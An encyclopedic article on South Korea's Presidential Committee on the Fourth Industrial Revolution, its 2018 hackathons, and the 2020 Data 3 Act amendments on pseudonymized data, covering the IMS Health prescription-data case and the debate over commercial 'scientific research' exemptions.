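# Korea's Presidential Committee on the Fourth Industrial Revolution and the 2020 Data 3 Act Amendments

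## Korean privacy law before 2018 and the dispute over de-identified data

The Presidential Committee on the Fourth Industrial Revolution (PCFIR) was an advisory body to the president of South Korea from 2017 to 2022. In 2018 it brought together companies, privacy groups, academics and ministries to settle when an organization may reuse personal data without asking the people concerned. In January 2020 the National Assembly set its own rules by amending three data laws, a package commonly called the Data 3 Act. The dispute began with 2016 government guidelines and continued up to an August 2026 law on using identifiable personal data to develop artificial intelligence.

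### Three laws and their regulators

The Personal Information Protection Act of 2011 (PIPA) was South Korea's general data protection law and covered every sector, but earlier laws still governed particular industries. The Credit Information Act applied to financial and credit data, and the Network Act applied to telecommunications and online services.

Each law had its own regulator. The Ministry of the Interior and Safety oversaw PIPA, the Financial Services Commission oversaw the Credit Information Act, and the Korea Communications Commission oversaw the Network Act. PIPA also created a Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), which had no enforcement powers. *Data protection in the age of big data* (2019) is a critical account by Korean Progressive Network Jinbonet, a digital rights group that took part in the dispute. It argues that this regulatory arrangement confused both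 data subjects (the people whom data describe) and controllers (the organizations that decide how to process the data), and that ministries cannot supervise data protection independently of the government they belong to.

Under Article 6 of the version of PIPA in force before 2020, PIPA governed data protection except where another statute had special provisions (quoted in Supreme Court of Korea, 2025).

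A controller needed the data subject's consent, or some other legal basis, to use personal data for a purpose other than the one for which it had collected them, or to give them to someone else. Recipients were under a similar rule, which prosecutors invoked in a case that reached the Supreme Court of Korea (2024). They had charged a man who photographed a copy of a driving license in some court papers and sent the picture to representatives of a residents' group in 2018. According to the charge, anyone who receives personal data from a controller may pass them on only with the data subject's separate consent or under a special provision of another law. The prosecutors lost because the lower court did not regard the court that had served the papers as a controller. For a company with millions of customers, asking each of them again before every new analysis was hardly practical, and industry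 pressed for a way to avoid doing so.

### One record in three forms

Korea's Personal Information Protection Act (PIPA) applied only to personal data, which it defined as information that identifies a living person, either by itself or when easily combined with other information. It had no separate category for partly disguised data. Participants in the 2018 talks later borrowed two such categories from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law.

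| Form | The record | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Kim Minji, born 4 May 1964, Mapo district, Seoul; metformin, 3 March 2014 | Data protection law applies |
| Pseudonymized data | Person 7F3K, woman born in 1964, Seoul; metformin, March 2014. The hospital keeps a separate list that links 7F3K to the name | Still personal data |
| Anonymous data | In March 2014, 4,120 women aged 45 to 54 in Seoul received metformin | Data protection law does not apply |

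*비식별 처리 분야의 국제 표준화 동향* ("Trends in international standardization of de-identification"; 최, 이 and colleagues, 2019), written by staff of two agencies that worked on de-identification, distinguishes pseudonymized data from anonymous data. Pseudonymized data need the same protection as any other personal data because someone with additional information can still infer whom a record describes. Anonymous data no longer allow anyone to identify a person, and organizations may use them freely.

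Researchers and companies tend to want the kind of data described in the middle row. It keeps one record per person, so an analyst can follow the same patient over several years or relate a drug to a later illness, which a table of totals does not allow. However, these records can also be linked back to named people.

### The guidelines of June 2016

On 30 June 2016, six government bodies, including the three regulators, jointly issued guidelines on "de-identification", which meant removing or replacing identifying elements until the data no longer identified an individual. Kim (2017), a director at the Ministry of the Interior, presented the policy as a search for ways to increase the value of data without violating the GDPR. The procedure had four stages, which a legal briefing on Mondaq describes in detail.

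A company first determined whether its data were personal. If they clearly were not, it could use them without further steps. Otherwise it had to delete or replace whatever identified people. The guidelines offered five methods, divided into seventeen techniques. The company could replace a name with a code (pseudonymization), report totals instead of individual values (aggregation), delete whole fields (data reduction), turn exact values into ranges (which the English version calls data suppression), or blank out part of a value, such as the last digits of a telephone number (masking).

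A panel of at least three experts then judged the result. Most of them had to come from outside the company, though the company's own privacy officer appointed them. They assessed whether someone could still easily combine the data with other information to identify a person. Their preferred test was k-anonymity, which requires every record to share its remaining identifying traits with at least k − 1 others. If k is 5 and the file includes a woman born in 1964 who lives in Mapo, it must include at least four other such women. Someone who knows that a neighbor is in the file then cannot tell which row is hers. But if all of these women take the same drug, that person still learns what the neighbor takes.

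After the panel's approval, the company still had to secure the data, watch for changes that made re-identification easier, and require in its contracts that, if the data became identifiable, recipients stop processing it and destroy it.

Under the guidelines, data that had passed the assessment were presumed to be no longer personal, so a company could analyze them for new purposes and give them to third parties without consent. The presumption held only until there was evidence to the contrary. A company that re-identified people and used the result would be using personal data beyond the purpose its customers had agreed to, and one that failed to destroy re-identified data immediately could be punished for collecting personal data without consent.

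The guidelines also let two companies combine their datasets through a designated agency. If a telephone company and an insurer wanted to study the customers they shared, they could not match their files by name. A temporary surrogate key replaced the names, giving each customer the same code in both files, and the agency matched the rows on that code. Each sector had its own agencies. For example, the Financial Security Institute and Korea Credit Information Services served finance, and the Social Security Information Service served health and welfare. The Korea Internet & Security Agency also ran a support center for all of them.

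Twenty companies used this route, according to Korean Progressive Network Jinbonet, and the combined data came to 340 million entries by August 2017. That is several times South Korea's population, so the figure cannot be a count of people.

PIPA contained no concept of de-identification, and critics of the guidelines argued that ministries could not create an exemption that the legislature had never enacted. The legal scholar 양 (2018), in *개인정보의 범위에 관한 연구* ("A study on the scope of personal information"), likewise found that the statutes did not address de-identification and that the guidelines were non-binding and had an unclear legal basis. The government also forbade companies to publish de-identified data because it knew that someone might re-identify the data. That ban is hard to reconcile with the presumption that the data were not personal.

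The ministries' position had some merit, because a statute that covers only identifiable people does not restrict other data, even if it never mentions "de-identification." But this helped a company only if its data really could not be used to identify anyone, and a panel's approval under non-binding guidelines could not settle that question for a court. The question already mattered a great deal in a case before the Korean courts.

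### The prescription-data case

The Korea Pharmaceutical Information Center, a foundation, supplied pharmacies with PM2000, a program for filing health insurance claims. From 2011 to 2014, it sold the details of 4.7 billion prescriptions to IMS Health Korea, the local branch of an international health-data company, for 1.6 billion won. According to Korean Progressive Network Jinbonet, none of the patients knew about the sale.

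*처방정보의 비식별화를 통한 제3자 제공과 관련한 형사판결 검토* ("Review of a criminal ruling on the provision of de-identified prescription data to a third party"), a lawyer's commentary on the later criminal judgment (Park, 2020), describes how the foundation collected and shared the data. In January 2011 the foundation updated PM2000 so that each pharmacy's computer automatically sent prescription data to a central server. For the first year the foundation passed on doctors' real names and license numbers. It encrypted patients' resident registration numbers from the start, and IMS Health Korea argued that the data were therefore not personal.

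A resident registration number is the 13-digit national identifier that South Koreans use with banks, employers and hospitals. The first six digits give the person's date of birth, the seventh gives their sex and century of birth, and the next four show where their birth was registered. The twelfth distinguishes people who share all of these, and the last is a check digit that anyone can calculate from the other twelve.

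The encryption replaced each digit of a resident registration number with a letter, using one table for the odd positions and another for the even ones. In *De-anonymizing South Korean Resident Registration Numbers Shared in Prescription Data* (2015), Sweeney and Yoo tried to break it using 23,163 encrypted numbers from the prescription records of people who had died. The tables they recovered convert the sample number 6405041024014 to fljkjlafbljod.

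Sweeney and Yoo's first experiment needed little more than a spreadsheet and some logic. The third digit of the number is the first digit of the birth month, so it can only be 0 or 1, and only the letters *a* and *j* appeared there in the data. Nine digits can follow a 0 (January to September), but only three can follow a 1 (October to December). Nine different letters followed *j* and three followed *a*, so *j* was 0 and *a* was 1. Sweeney and Yoo applied similar reasoning to the days of the month, the sex digit and the sequence number, then used the check digits to calculate the remaining letters.

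The second experiment used check digits instead of birthdays. A computer treated each encrypted number as an equation that its check digit had to satisfy, and discarded every assignment of digits to letters that failed. After 16 rounds, ten candidate tables remained. Only one used all ten digits, and it was identical to the table from the first experiment.

Both experiments decoded all 23,163 numbers. The check digit was correct in all but two. One of these was a foreigner's registration number, which follows other rules, and the other looked like an error in the records. Sweeney and Yoo could not show directly that IMS Health had received data in this form, but presumed so from the file format. The criminal case later largely supported this presumption. The court record describes the same alternating substitution, with some random letters added at the ends, and investigators also decoded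 it easily.

Meanwhile, after the ministry criticized the encryption as weak, the foundation had switched in June 2014 to SHA-512, a one-way function whose output cannot simply be reversed. From October 2014 it applied the function to the patient's name, date of birth and sex instead of the registration number. This was a serious improvement in itself, but the foundation also gave IMS Health Korea tables that matched each new code to the old one, presumably to keep each patient's history continuous. Anyone with the tables could trace the newest code back to the original letters, and from those to the registration number.

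About 2,000 doctors and patients sued for 5.4 billion won in damages. In 2017 the Seoul Central District Court found that the foundation and IMS Health Korea had violated PIPA, because the encryption used until June 2014 was too weak to prevent identification, but the court awarded no damages. According to Korea Biomedical Review, this was because the data had not leaked beyond IMS Health Korea, no one had used them for crime, and the period for bringing a claim had run out.

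The civil courts also disagreed about the test. The trial court accepted that adequately de-identified data fall outside PIPA, but held that data stay personal if the possibility of re-identification is marked. The appeal court required only that the possibility reasonably exist. The criminal trial court, which ruled on 14 February 2020, applied the appeal court's stricter standard and held that the data from all three periods were personal. The matching tables were decisive for the later two. The judges still acquitted the foundation, IMS Health Korea and their staff, because a conviction required intent and they saw no sign that the defendants had meant to process identifiable data. The defendants had kept encrypting, had no motive to decode the numbers, and had begun the business before PIPA took effect. Only a software supplier was fined.

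Park welcomed the acquittal and expected prosecutors to now find it hard to convict any company that had taken de-identification measures. The courts had found a breach of the law affecting billions of prescriptions, but patients received no compensation at first instance. The ruling on the matching tables also showed a limit of any procedure that certifies a dataset, because whether the codes identified anyone depended on what else the recipient held.

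### Hospital data and the complaint of 2017

The Health Insurance Review and Assessment Service, the public body that examines medical claims, had made similar sales. In 2011 it sold data on elderly patients to Samsung Life for calculating premiums and developing insurance products. In 2015 it sold data on 1.1 million hospitalized patients to KB Life Insurance for what it called insurance product research. It did not ask any of the patients for consent. According to Korean Progressive Network Jinbonet, it defended the sales as IMS Health Korea had, arguing that the data were not personal because it had deleted or encrypted names and registration numbers. To privacy groups, these sales showed what companies would mean by "research" if the law ever made an exception for it.

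In November 2017, Jinbonet and other civic groups filed a criminal complaint alleging PIPA violations by the companies that had combined customer data under the guidelines and the agencies that had matched the data for them. 최 and colleagues, writing from two of the designated agencies, report that companies and agencies immediately stopped all de-identification work and all use of de-identified data, including the combination of datasets.

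The groups had thus stopped companies from using the guidelines without obtaining a judgment. Industry now needed a statute, because relying on the guidelines exposed its staff to prosecution. The groups also had reason to talk, since a complaint could not give the PIPC enforcement powers or add limits on reuse to PIPA, and the government still planned to develop a data industry. The committee invited both sides to the first of two closed discussions in early 2018.

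## The Presidential Committee and its two hackathons of 2018

### An advisory body under the president

The committee took its name from the theme of the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in January 2016. The Forum used "Fourth Industrial Revolution" to mean an economy in which almost every device is online and artificial intelligence analyzes the data they produce. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program developed by Google, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Most South Koreans had expected Lee to win, and the press began to write about the Fourth Industrial Revolution constantly. According to the Japan Science and Technology Agency's *South Korea's Science and Technology* (2024), candidates in the 2017 presidential election used the phrase in their pledges and debates.

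The agency's account also suggests why a body concerned with new industries turned to privacy law so early. A 2016 Korean evaluation rated the country's big-data technology at 77.3, against 100 for the leading country. The agency lists the rules on data and personal information among South Korea's weaknesses at the time, because they could hold back new industries.

The government launched the committee on 11 October 2017, in President Moon Jae-in's first year. Yu's presentation on the government's response to the Fourth Industrial Revolution describes a body with one chair and at most 30 members. They were to review and coordinate policy, promote new industries and better regulation, and build public consensus. Chang Byung-gyu was the first chair and still held the post in November 2018, according to *세계 인공지능 석학·리더들, 11월 29일 한국에 온다* (2018), a Ministry of Science and ICT press release about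 an AI conference. The committee could recommend changes to the law, but ministries had to work out the details and only the National Assembly could pass them.

### How a hackathon worked

The committee's hackathons were full-day, closed-door meetings at which the parties to a regulatory dispute tried to agree on new rules, unlike the timed programming events that usually go by that name. Mobile World Live, a telecommunications news site, reports that a later science minister, Choi Ki-young, described these meetings as a way to promote consensus. He said the government's strategy was to minimize conflict between stakeholders when it carried out reforms.

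The committee invited industry, civil society, academics and government officials to discuss personal data at a hackathon, where opponents could argue their positions before anyone drafted a bill. The government had written the 2016 guidelines itself, and privacy groups had responded by filing a criminal complaint.

The hackathon was a place for discussing policy rather than deciding it, according to Korean Progressive Network Jinbonet, so ministries still had to turn any agreement into proposals and take them to the National Assembly. A group that made concessions on data reuse in return for a stronger regulator, for example, could not be sure of getting the regulator. Ministries could also propose changes that went beyond the agreement.

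### What industry and the privacy groups wanted

Companies wanted to reuse and combine customer data without asking for consent again or risking prosecution. In *Research on the Use of Pseudonym Data*, written after the law had passed, Kim (2020) explains this commercial interest from inside SK Telecom, a mobile operator. Most companies have data only about their own customers. They can use it to keep those customers, but not to learn about the people they want to win over. Data from another industry could fill that gap.

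The 2016 guidelines had allowed such combinations, but Kim reports that companies found the procedure slow and expensive. They had to de-identify their data and have them assessed before an agency matched the files, then do both again with the combined file before taking it away. Each round removed detail, so the combined file could be much less useful than the originals.

The lawyers Ku Tae-eon and Kim Borami (2018) argued the wider question in essays that the Korea Legislation Research Institute published side by side in the winter of 2018. They wrote after the hackathons and do not say whether they took part, but their essays give a good idea of how far apart the two camps were.

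Ku argued industry's side. Ku wrote that if Iron Man fought over Seoul, he would crash while pressing the consent buttons on his helmet screen. Korean law required separate consent in advance, and a company that failed to get it risked criminal punishment of up to five years in prison or a fine of 50 million won. Companies responded by hiding long terms behind a few buttons, which users pressed without reading the terms. Ku thought this left users worse off, because once a company had the click, it had met its legal duty and the authorities could do little about how it used the data. Older people, children and people with disabilities were the least likely to understand what they were accepting.

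Ku proposed two alternatives. A company could explain its uses of data properly and ask once for consent to all of them, or the law could require prior consent only for sensitive or identifying data and leave companies free to use the rest. Ku also wanted regulators to respond to minor mistakes with correction orders instead of prosecutions.

Kim Borami agreed that people were not giving real consent, but drew the opposite conclusion. The essay cites a 2017 resolution in which the UN Human Rights Council expressed concern that people do not freely and knowingly consent to the reuse and resale of their data. Kim wanted the law to give people more control over their data, including limits on profiling (the automated analysis of a person's traits or behavior) and a duty to explain how it works.

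Kim Borami also cited industry evidence against the guidelines. SK Telecom had led a government-funded trial of de-identification, which published its final report in April 2017. K-anonymity alone does not hide which drug a person takes when everyone in the group takes the same one. The trial added l-diversity, which requires several different drugs within the group, and t-closeness, which requires the mix of drugs in the group to resemble the mix in the whole file. According to Kim Borami, the report found that even with these tests, a considerable possibility of re-identification could remain when companies combined their data. The government kept the guidelines in use anyway.

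This finding undermined the guidelines' presumption that approved data were no longer personal. It does not show that anyone re-identified customers, and the risk depends on which datasets a company combines.

The privacy groups had also called for an independent data protection authority with full powers since before PIPA existed, but the PIPC they got in 2011 could not enforce the law. Jinbonet insists that Korean civil society did not oppose big data or artificial intelligence as such, but objected to companies using these technologies as a reason to override people's control over their own information.

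### The agreement of February and April 2018

The committee held two hackathons on personal data, in February and April 2018. The dates come from lecture slides by the lawyer Kim Sang-cheon, *데이터3법 현황과 주요이슈* ("The Data 3 Act: current state and main issues", 2020).

The participants agreed to drop the term "de-identification" and to divide information into personal, pseudonymized and anonymous data, following the GDPR. The European law took effect on 25 May 2018, a month after the second meeting, so no regulator had yet applied these categories. Korean companies still had a practical reason to learn them because, as Kim of SK Telecom points out, the GDPR also covers foreign businesses that handle the data of people in the EU, for instance through online sales. Fines can reach 4 percent of worldwide turnover or 20 million euros, whichever is higher.

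The change in terminology had legal consequences. Under the 2016 guidelines, a hospital could presume that coded patient records were no longer personal data once a panel had approved them, but under the new scheme such records remained personal data.

This gave privacy groups an acknowledgment that coded records about individuals still needed legal protection, and gave industry a category that the Assembly could write into a statute. Such a statute could provide the legal basis that the guidelines had always lacked.

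The participants shared the term "pseudonymized data" but could not agree on the purposes for which a company might use such data without consent. Kim Borami's essay argued that European law treats pseudonymization as one of the safeguards for processing personal data, whereas many people in South Korea misread it as a condition that, once met, allowed a company to use the data actively. An industry lawyer and a privacy campaigner could therefore both support "pseudonymized data" and expect quite different laws.

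Accounts differ on how much the hackathons settled. Jinbonet reports that the participants failed to agree on the scope of use, and cites a 2018 survey of data protection and human rights by Chamsesang for the National Human Rights Commission. But Kim Sang-cheon credits the hackathons with both the definition of pseudonymized data and the legal basis for using it. 최 and colleagues also treat the agreement, along with the GDPR, as the government's basis for making it easier for companies to use pseudonymized data.

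Jinbonet was campaigning against the resulting bills when it wrote its account, so it had a reason to stress what remained unsettled. Its version is still more convincing on this point, because neither of the other accounts names any purpose that the participants approved. Both are compatible with an agreement that the law should permit some reuse, with later discussions to settle the details, which were the main thing the two sides disagreed about.

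### From the hackathons to the data strategy

The National Assembly had its own special committee on the Fourth Industrial Revolution, which finished its work in May 2018 with five policy recommendations and four legislative ones on protecting and using personal information. 최 and colleagues report that the committee urged the government to promote the use of de-identified information. According to Kim Sang-cheon, it also wanted to remove overlapping provisions from the data laws to deal with the confusion of having several statutes and regulators.

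A month later the presidential committee approved a Data Industry Revitalization Strategy, according to Choi's newspaper report on the passage of the laws, *The 'Data Highway' Mentioned by Moon Takes One and a Half Years*. The strategy treated data as a key to future industrial competitiveness and called for South Korea to build a data economy.

최 and colleagues instead date the strategy to August 2018. The two dates probably refer to the committee's approval of the strategy in June and the government's public promotion of it in August. That month, President Moon spoke at an event on data regulation in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul, and the government presented its plans under the slogan "the country that handles data best."

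The open question had meanwhile passed to the ministries and lawmakers. Choi reports that the government discussed its proposals several times with industry and civic groups before members of the ruling party introduced the bills in November. The privacy groups still opposed the bills.

The old term also remained in use. In April 2019, a year after the second hackathon, the Korea Internet & Security Agency's support center held a competition in "de-identification technology." It and the Financial Security Institute were also drafting international standards under that name. Engineers still found the term convenient for the techniques, whatever the legal category of the resulting data.

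### The committee's later data work

In April 2020, three months after the Data 3 Act passed, the committee reviewed its first two terms. Buaeri reports in *4th Committee Strengthens Government Policy Recommendation Function, Reflecting on "Tada Issue" Response* that the committee took credit for the "social consensus" behind the amendments. It also admitted limitations, with the conflict over the ride-hailing service Tada in mind, and decided to make more recommendations of its own to the government.

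Data policy became the committee's main business in early 2021. Prime Minister Jung Sye-kyun became co-chair alongside Yoon Sung-ro, the private-sector chair, and the committee set up a Data Special Committee with 26 members from the private sector and 24 from government and public bodies. On 17 February it approved the Korea Data 119 Project, named for its eleven long-term tasks and nine services for the public. The tasks included opening up government data and appointing a chief data officer in each agency. One service was an app for people to see their own health records.

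The same meeting covered the agreements from the ninth hackathon, which returned to the subject of consent. According to Cha, in *Jung Sye-kyun*, participants wanted consent forms to carry a traffic-light rating of excellent, average or insufficient. Companies would no longer need consent to collect data essential to a contract with the customer. The participants also supported a right to data portability, which lets people have their data transferred to another company. The consent proposals partly addressed Ku's complaint about meaningless clicks, and the portability right would give people more of the control that Kim Borami had asked for.

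At its second meeting, on 27 April 2021, the Data Special Committee discussed why companies had made so little use of pseudonymized data in the eight months since the Data 3 Act amendments took effect, according to Cha's *4th Committee Holds 2nd Data Special Committee Meeting*. That July, the full committee announced measures to encourage public bodies to buy data from private companies, the journalist Koo reported.

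The committee closed in 2022. That September, the Ministry of Science and ICT launched a National Data Policy Committee. Oh's *'National Data Policy Committee' Launched... Driving New Industry Growth Through Public-Private Synergy* describes it as the government's new "control tower" for data.

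## The January 2020 amendments and the dispute over commercial research

### From the bills to the vote

Three lawmakers from the ruling Democratic Party introduced the bills on 15 November 2018. In Jae-geun sponsored the PIPA amendment, Roh Woong-rae the Network Act amendment and Kim Byung-wook the Credit Information Act amendment. An Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute report, *지능정보사회 대비 데이터 법제도 개선 방향* ("Directions for improving data law for the intelligent information society"), traces the bills to the agreements reached at the hackathons (설, 신 and 김, 2020).

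The Assembly took almost fourteen months to pass the amendments. Choi reports little disagreement over them between the ruling and opposition parties, and attributes the delay to political fights that kept committees from working. President Moon asked for quick passage in a speech to the Assembly in October 2019. A month later Park Yong-man, chairman of the Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry, made the same appeal and called the data industry "the crude oil of future industries." The bills cleared their standing committees in December but spent over a month in the Legislation and Judiciary Committee while the parties fought over the budget and other legislation, according to Oh's *'Data 3 Acts' Passed by National Assembly... Boosting Personal Information Utilization*.

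On the morning of 9 January 2020, the Citizens' Coalition for Economic Justice and other civic groups held a press conference at the Assembly with Chae I-bae, a lawmaker from the small Bareunmirae Party. According to Choi's *AI Diagnosis and Customized Financial Products*, they called the package a "personal information theft law" and accused its supporters of forcing it through for companies without social consensus. Chae also opposed the package in the Legislation and Judiciary Committee that day. Before the final vote, Kim Jong-dae and Chu Hye-seon of the left-wing Justice Party urged the Assembly to reject the three bills, but it passed them all.

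This complaint contradicts the presidential committee's later claim of a "social consensus" behind the amendments. The opponents cared about what companies could do with pseudonymized data, and the hackathons had reached no agreement on that. 金 (2022), in *韓国における2020年データ三法をめぐる評価と課題* ("Korea's 2020 Data 3 Act: assessment and issues"), also criticizes the lack of consensus-building over permitted uses.

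### What changed in PIPA

The amended law adopted the hackathons' three categories, and a new Article 58-2 excluded anonymous data from PIPA. The Korea Legislation Research Institute's translation, *Personal Information Protection Act* (2020), contains the 2020 wording.

The amendment also changed the test for data that identify someone only in combination with other information. A controller now had to consider the time, cost and technology needed to identify the person, and how likely anyone was to obtain the other information. 설 and colleagues think this narrowed the definition of personal data. The change would probably not have helped IMS Health Korea, which already had the matching tables.

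The Interior Ministry published a sample record, reproduced in a client briefing by the law firm Shin & Kim (2020), to show how pseudonymization could go wrong. The record described a National Assembly member living in Masan, part of the city of Changwon. In the faulty version, the ministry deleted the name and birth date, encrypted the mobile number and shortened the address, but left in the occupation. Very few Assembly members live in Masan, so the record still identified the person.

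The ministry's corrected version also removed the occupation but kept the exact average bank balance (4,567,900 won) and debt (45,896,789 won), which the person's own bank could presumably look up. Only the anonymous version replaced these figures with ranges.

Article 28-2 settled what the hackathons had left open by letting controllers process pseudonymized data without consent for statistics, scientific research and archiving in the public interest. The list ended in "etc.", so it was unclear whether other purposes were also allowed. A controller that gave the data to someone else had to leave out anything that could identify a person.

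The amendments also required companies to store the additional information separately and to record what they used the data for and who received them. Article 28-5 banned anyone from processing pseudonymized data to identify a person. If a company identified someone by accident, it had to stop processing the data and destroy the identifying information.

A company that deliberately re-identified data faced a penalty of up to 3 percent of its total sales. The person responsible risked up to five years in prison or a fine of 50 million won, as did anyone who broke the rules on permitted purposes or on combining datasets. A company that failed to destroy accidentally identified data faced an administrative fine of up to 30 million won.

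Article 28-7 removed many of the rights people normally had over their data once it was pseudonymized. They could not ask to see the data, have it corrected or deleted, or stop a company from processing it. The company was also exempt from the usual duties to tell people where it had obtained the data, notify them of a leak, and destroy the data after use.

The amendments also let a controller use data that still identified people, or give them to others, without new consent if the new purpose was reasonably related to the original one. Lawyers call this "compatible use." Under Articles 15 and 17, the controller had to consider whether it would disadvantage the person and whether the data had been protected, for instance by encryption. Companies could thus avoid asking for consent again at each stage of a service, and unlike Article 28-2, the rule was not limited to research or statistics.

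The PIPC gained the powers privacy groups had wanted since before 2011, but not the full independence they had also wanted. It became a central government agency under the prime minister and took over the data protection work of the Interior Ministry and the Korea Communications Commission. It could now inspect companies, order them to stop violations and fine them. Parties in the Assembly nominated five of its nine commissioners, who served three-year terms and were protected against arbitrary dismissal.

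The prime minister could not supervise the PIPC's investigations or its handling of complaints, but could still supervise its work on policy and law reform. Korean Progressive Network Jinbonet had objected to this arrangement while the bill was pending. The PIPC could also give only recommendations, not orders, to ministries that broke the law.

### How a telephone company and an insurer could combine data

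Shin & Kim gave an example of what companies might do under the new law. A telephone company could combine its data on how customers drive with a car insurer's data on what insurance they have, and the two could work out insurance rates for different driving styles.

Suppose Kim Minji is a customer of both the telephone company and the insurer. The telephone company removes her name and number from its file, which then describes a woman born in 1964 who lives in Seoul and brakes hard nine times per 100 kilometers. The insurer's file shows that the same woman has made two claims in three years. Each company keeps any list that could restore her name separate from its file.

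Article 28-3 barred the companies from matching these files themselves, so they had to apply to an agency designated by the PIPC or another government body. As under the 2016 guidelines, the agency matched the rows on a shared code. The first draft of the PIPA enforcement decree had the Korea Internet & Security Agency generate this code, while the decree for the Credit Information Act let companies generate it themselves.

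The agency then produces one row with Kim's birth year, city, braking and claims. This row reveals more about her than either original, and she may be the only woman of her age in Seoul with that combination. The companies must therefore process the joined file again before taking it away, perhaps by replacing her birth year with "aged 50 to 59" and her braking figure with a range. The head of the agency must approve the release.

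If drivers who brake hard turn out to make more claims, the insurer can use this finding to design a new rate. But it cannot search the file for Kim and raise her premium. To charge her according to her own braking, it would need another legal basis for using her driving data, such as her consent. According to 金, the PIPC's later guidelines similarly treated market research as statistics, but not the use of data to single out individuals for personalized marketing.

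Kim would probably never learn of this, and she could not have her row removed. Jinbonet also doubted that a telephone company would give such data away. It expected companies to demand money or other customer data in return, so that pseudonymized records would circulate among many firms.

Companies still had to disguise their data twice, a requirement SK Telecom's Kim had objected to, but they now had a statute to rely on if someone filed another criminal complaint.

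### The Credit Information Act and the Network Act

The amended Credit Information Act also allowed the use of pseudonymized data without consent, but its wording was more explicit than PIPA's. According to 金, Article 32 stated that statistics included commercial work such as market research, and that research included industrial research.

The act also gave people new rights over their financial data. They could have their data transferred from one financial company to another, which was the basis for "MyData", a new type of business that would manage customers' financial data for them. If a computer alone assessed their credit, they could ask how, submit information in their favor, correct errors and request a new result. The Financial Services Commission would rate companies' requests for consent, and companies had to show customers the rating. A year later, participants in the committee's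 ninth hackathon proposed a similar rating for consent forms.

The Credit Information Act bill raised the maximum damages a company could face for misusing personal data from three to five times the loss, according to the FSC's *Revision Bill on Credit Information Act Moves Ahead at National Assembly* (2019). The bill also gave people some of the control over automated decisions that the lawyer Kim Borami had called for in 2018. The 2020 PIPA amendment had no equivalent for other industries.

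The Assembly mostly removed provisions from the Network Act. It deleted rules on matters that PIPA already covered, such as sensitive data and security, and moved others into PIPA as special rules for online services. Supervision passed from the Korea Communications Commission to the PIPC. The Network Act kept its rules on apps' access to phone functions and on the agencies that verify people's identity online.

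The rules remained inconsistent after they were moved into one law. As 金 points out, an ordinary company that collected personal data without consent faced an administrative fine of up to 50 million won, while someone at an online service could go to prison for up to five years for doing the same.

The boundary between PIPA and the Credit Information Act was also disputed. Most legal scholars thought the Credit Information Act covered mainly financial companies, according to 설 and colleagues. But the amended act defined its users so broadly that some lawyers thought it also governed the customer data of ordinary businesses. Online shops protested in August 2020 when the government included their customers' orders in the information covered by the new MyData business.

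### The argument over "scientific research"

PIPA defined scientific research as research that applies scientific methods, including technological development, applied research and "privately funded research." Jinbonet called the definition circular and asked whether any scientific research does not apply scientific methods. It feared that a company could use the data just by calling its work research.

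One of the bill's sponsors, In Jae-geun, had explained in a statement of reasons that scientific research included industrial purposes such as developing new technologies, products and services. Companies needed this because few would invest in combining data if they could not use the results in a product. Jang Jin-seong, who headed medical AI at JLK Inspection, a maker of diagnostic imaging products, told Choi that broader access to medical data would help research.

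Civic groups wanted a narrower exception. In Jinbonet's account, they accepted research whose results were published and added to society's knowledge, but saw no reason to limit people's rights for a company's private benefit. On 17 February 2020, civic groups asked the Interior Ministry to limit "scientific research" to academic work and called for another amendment to the Credit Information Act because they considered its exception too broad.

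Both sides appealed to the GDPR. Its Article 5 treats further use of personal data for archiving in the public interest, scientific research or statistics as compatible with the original purpose if controllers follow the safeguards in Article 89. Recital 159, an explanatory passage, describes what research means.

| Question | GDPR | PIPA as amended in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Does commercial research count? | Recital 159 calls for a broad reading that includes technological development and privately funded research | Article 2 uses almost the same list |
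| Must researchers use anonymous data where possible? | Article 89 requires it if the research can achieve its purpose that way | Article 3 requires controllers to "endeavor" to do so |
| How long may they keep the data? | Article 5 allows longer storage for research, with safeguards | Article 28-7 lifts the ordinary duty to destroy data |
| May the law limit people's rights? | Article 89 lets EU or national law limit certain rights where they would prevent or seriously impair the research | Article 28-7 removes most rights in every case |

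The government had the better argument about commercial research. Recital 159 explicitly includes privately funded research and does not contain the publication requirement Jinbonet wanted. However, it also refers to the EU's goal of a European Research Area in which scientific knowledge circulates freely. Recitals help courts interpret the law but are not binding rules. Jinbonet also cited the British data protection authority, which did not regard market research or customer satisfaction surveys as scientific research. The Korean bill still covered market research, as a form of statistics.

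Jinbonet was more persuasive about the safeguards. European law distinguishes rights that would actually obstruct the research from those that would not, but Article 28-7 did not. The GDPR does exempt controllers from most individual requests if they can show that they cannot identify the person. This exemption might cover an insurer that had received only coded rows, but a telephone company that still held the list linking the codes to its customers would find it harder to rely on.

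In 2019 Jinbonet objected that the bill did not require companies to use anonymous data where it would be enough. The enacted Article 3 did contain such a duty, but its wording, "endeavor," is much weaker than the European requirement. KLRI's *Personal Information Protection Act* (2023) shows that a later amendment met the objection to indefinite retention by restoring the duty to destroy pseudonymized data.

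Most scholars thought that PIPA allowed industrial research, even though it lacked the explicit wording of the Credit Information Act, because the bill's stated purpose was so clear. The PIPC adopted the same reading in its guidelines of 24 September 2020. Research had to investigate a verifiable question by systematic and objective methods, but a company could conduct it to develop a new product. This gave Jinbonet a partial answer about the definition, since calling something research was not enough, but it did not limit who benefited.

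### The enforcement decree

The Assembly had left important details to a presidential decree. The government published its draft of the decree on 31 March 2020, and this time the main critic was industry.

Companies objected most to the rules on compatible use. PIPA required only a reasonable relationship between the old purpose and the new one, but the draft required companies to meet four conditions. The new purpose had to be substantially related to the original one. People had to be able to foresee the new use from how the company had collected their data and normally handled such data. The use could not unfairly harm their interests or anyone else's. If pseudonymized data would be enough, the company had to use them.

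Few companies expected to meet all four requirements. At a seminar at Seoul National University, participants argued that the government had exceeded its authority by making the decree stricter than the statute. By contrast, the corresponding finance rules only listed factors to consider.

The draft also required companies to analyze combined data inside the agency that had matched it, unless they could not do the work there. Kang and Kim (2020), in *Recent major amendments to three South Korean data privacy laws*, report that many companies thought this would discourage the use of big data. At a public discussion on 29 April, industry representatives complained about having to travel and wait. They also wanted to bring the data in-house so that they could automatically retrain their AI models at regular intervals, which visits to a secure room would not allow.

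The presidential committee mediated again, holding a meeting on finance on 14 May and another on information and communications on 28 May. In June the Interior Ministry announced that it would revise the draft, and the government's Regulatory Reform Committee recommended changes to the rules on compatible use.

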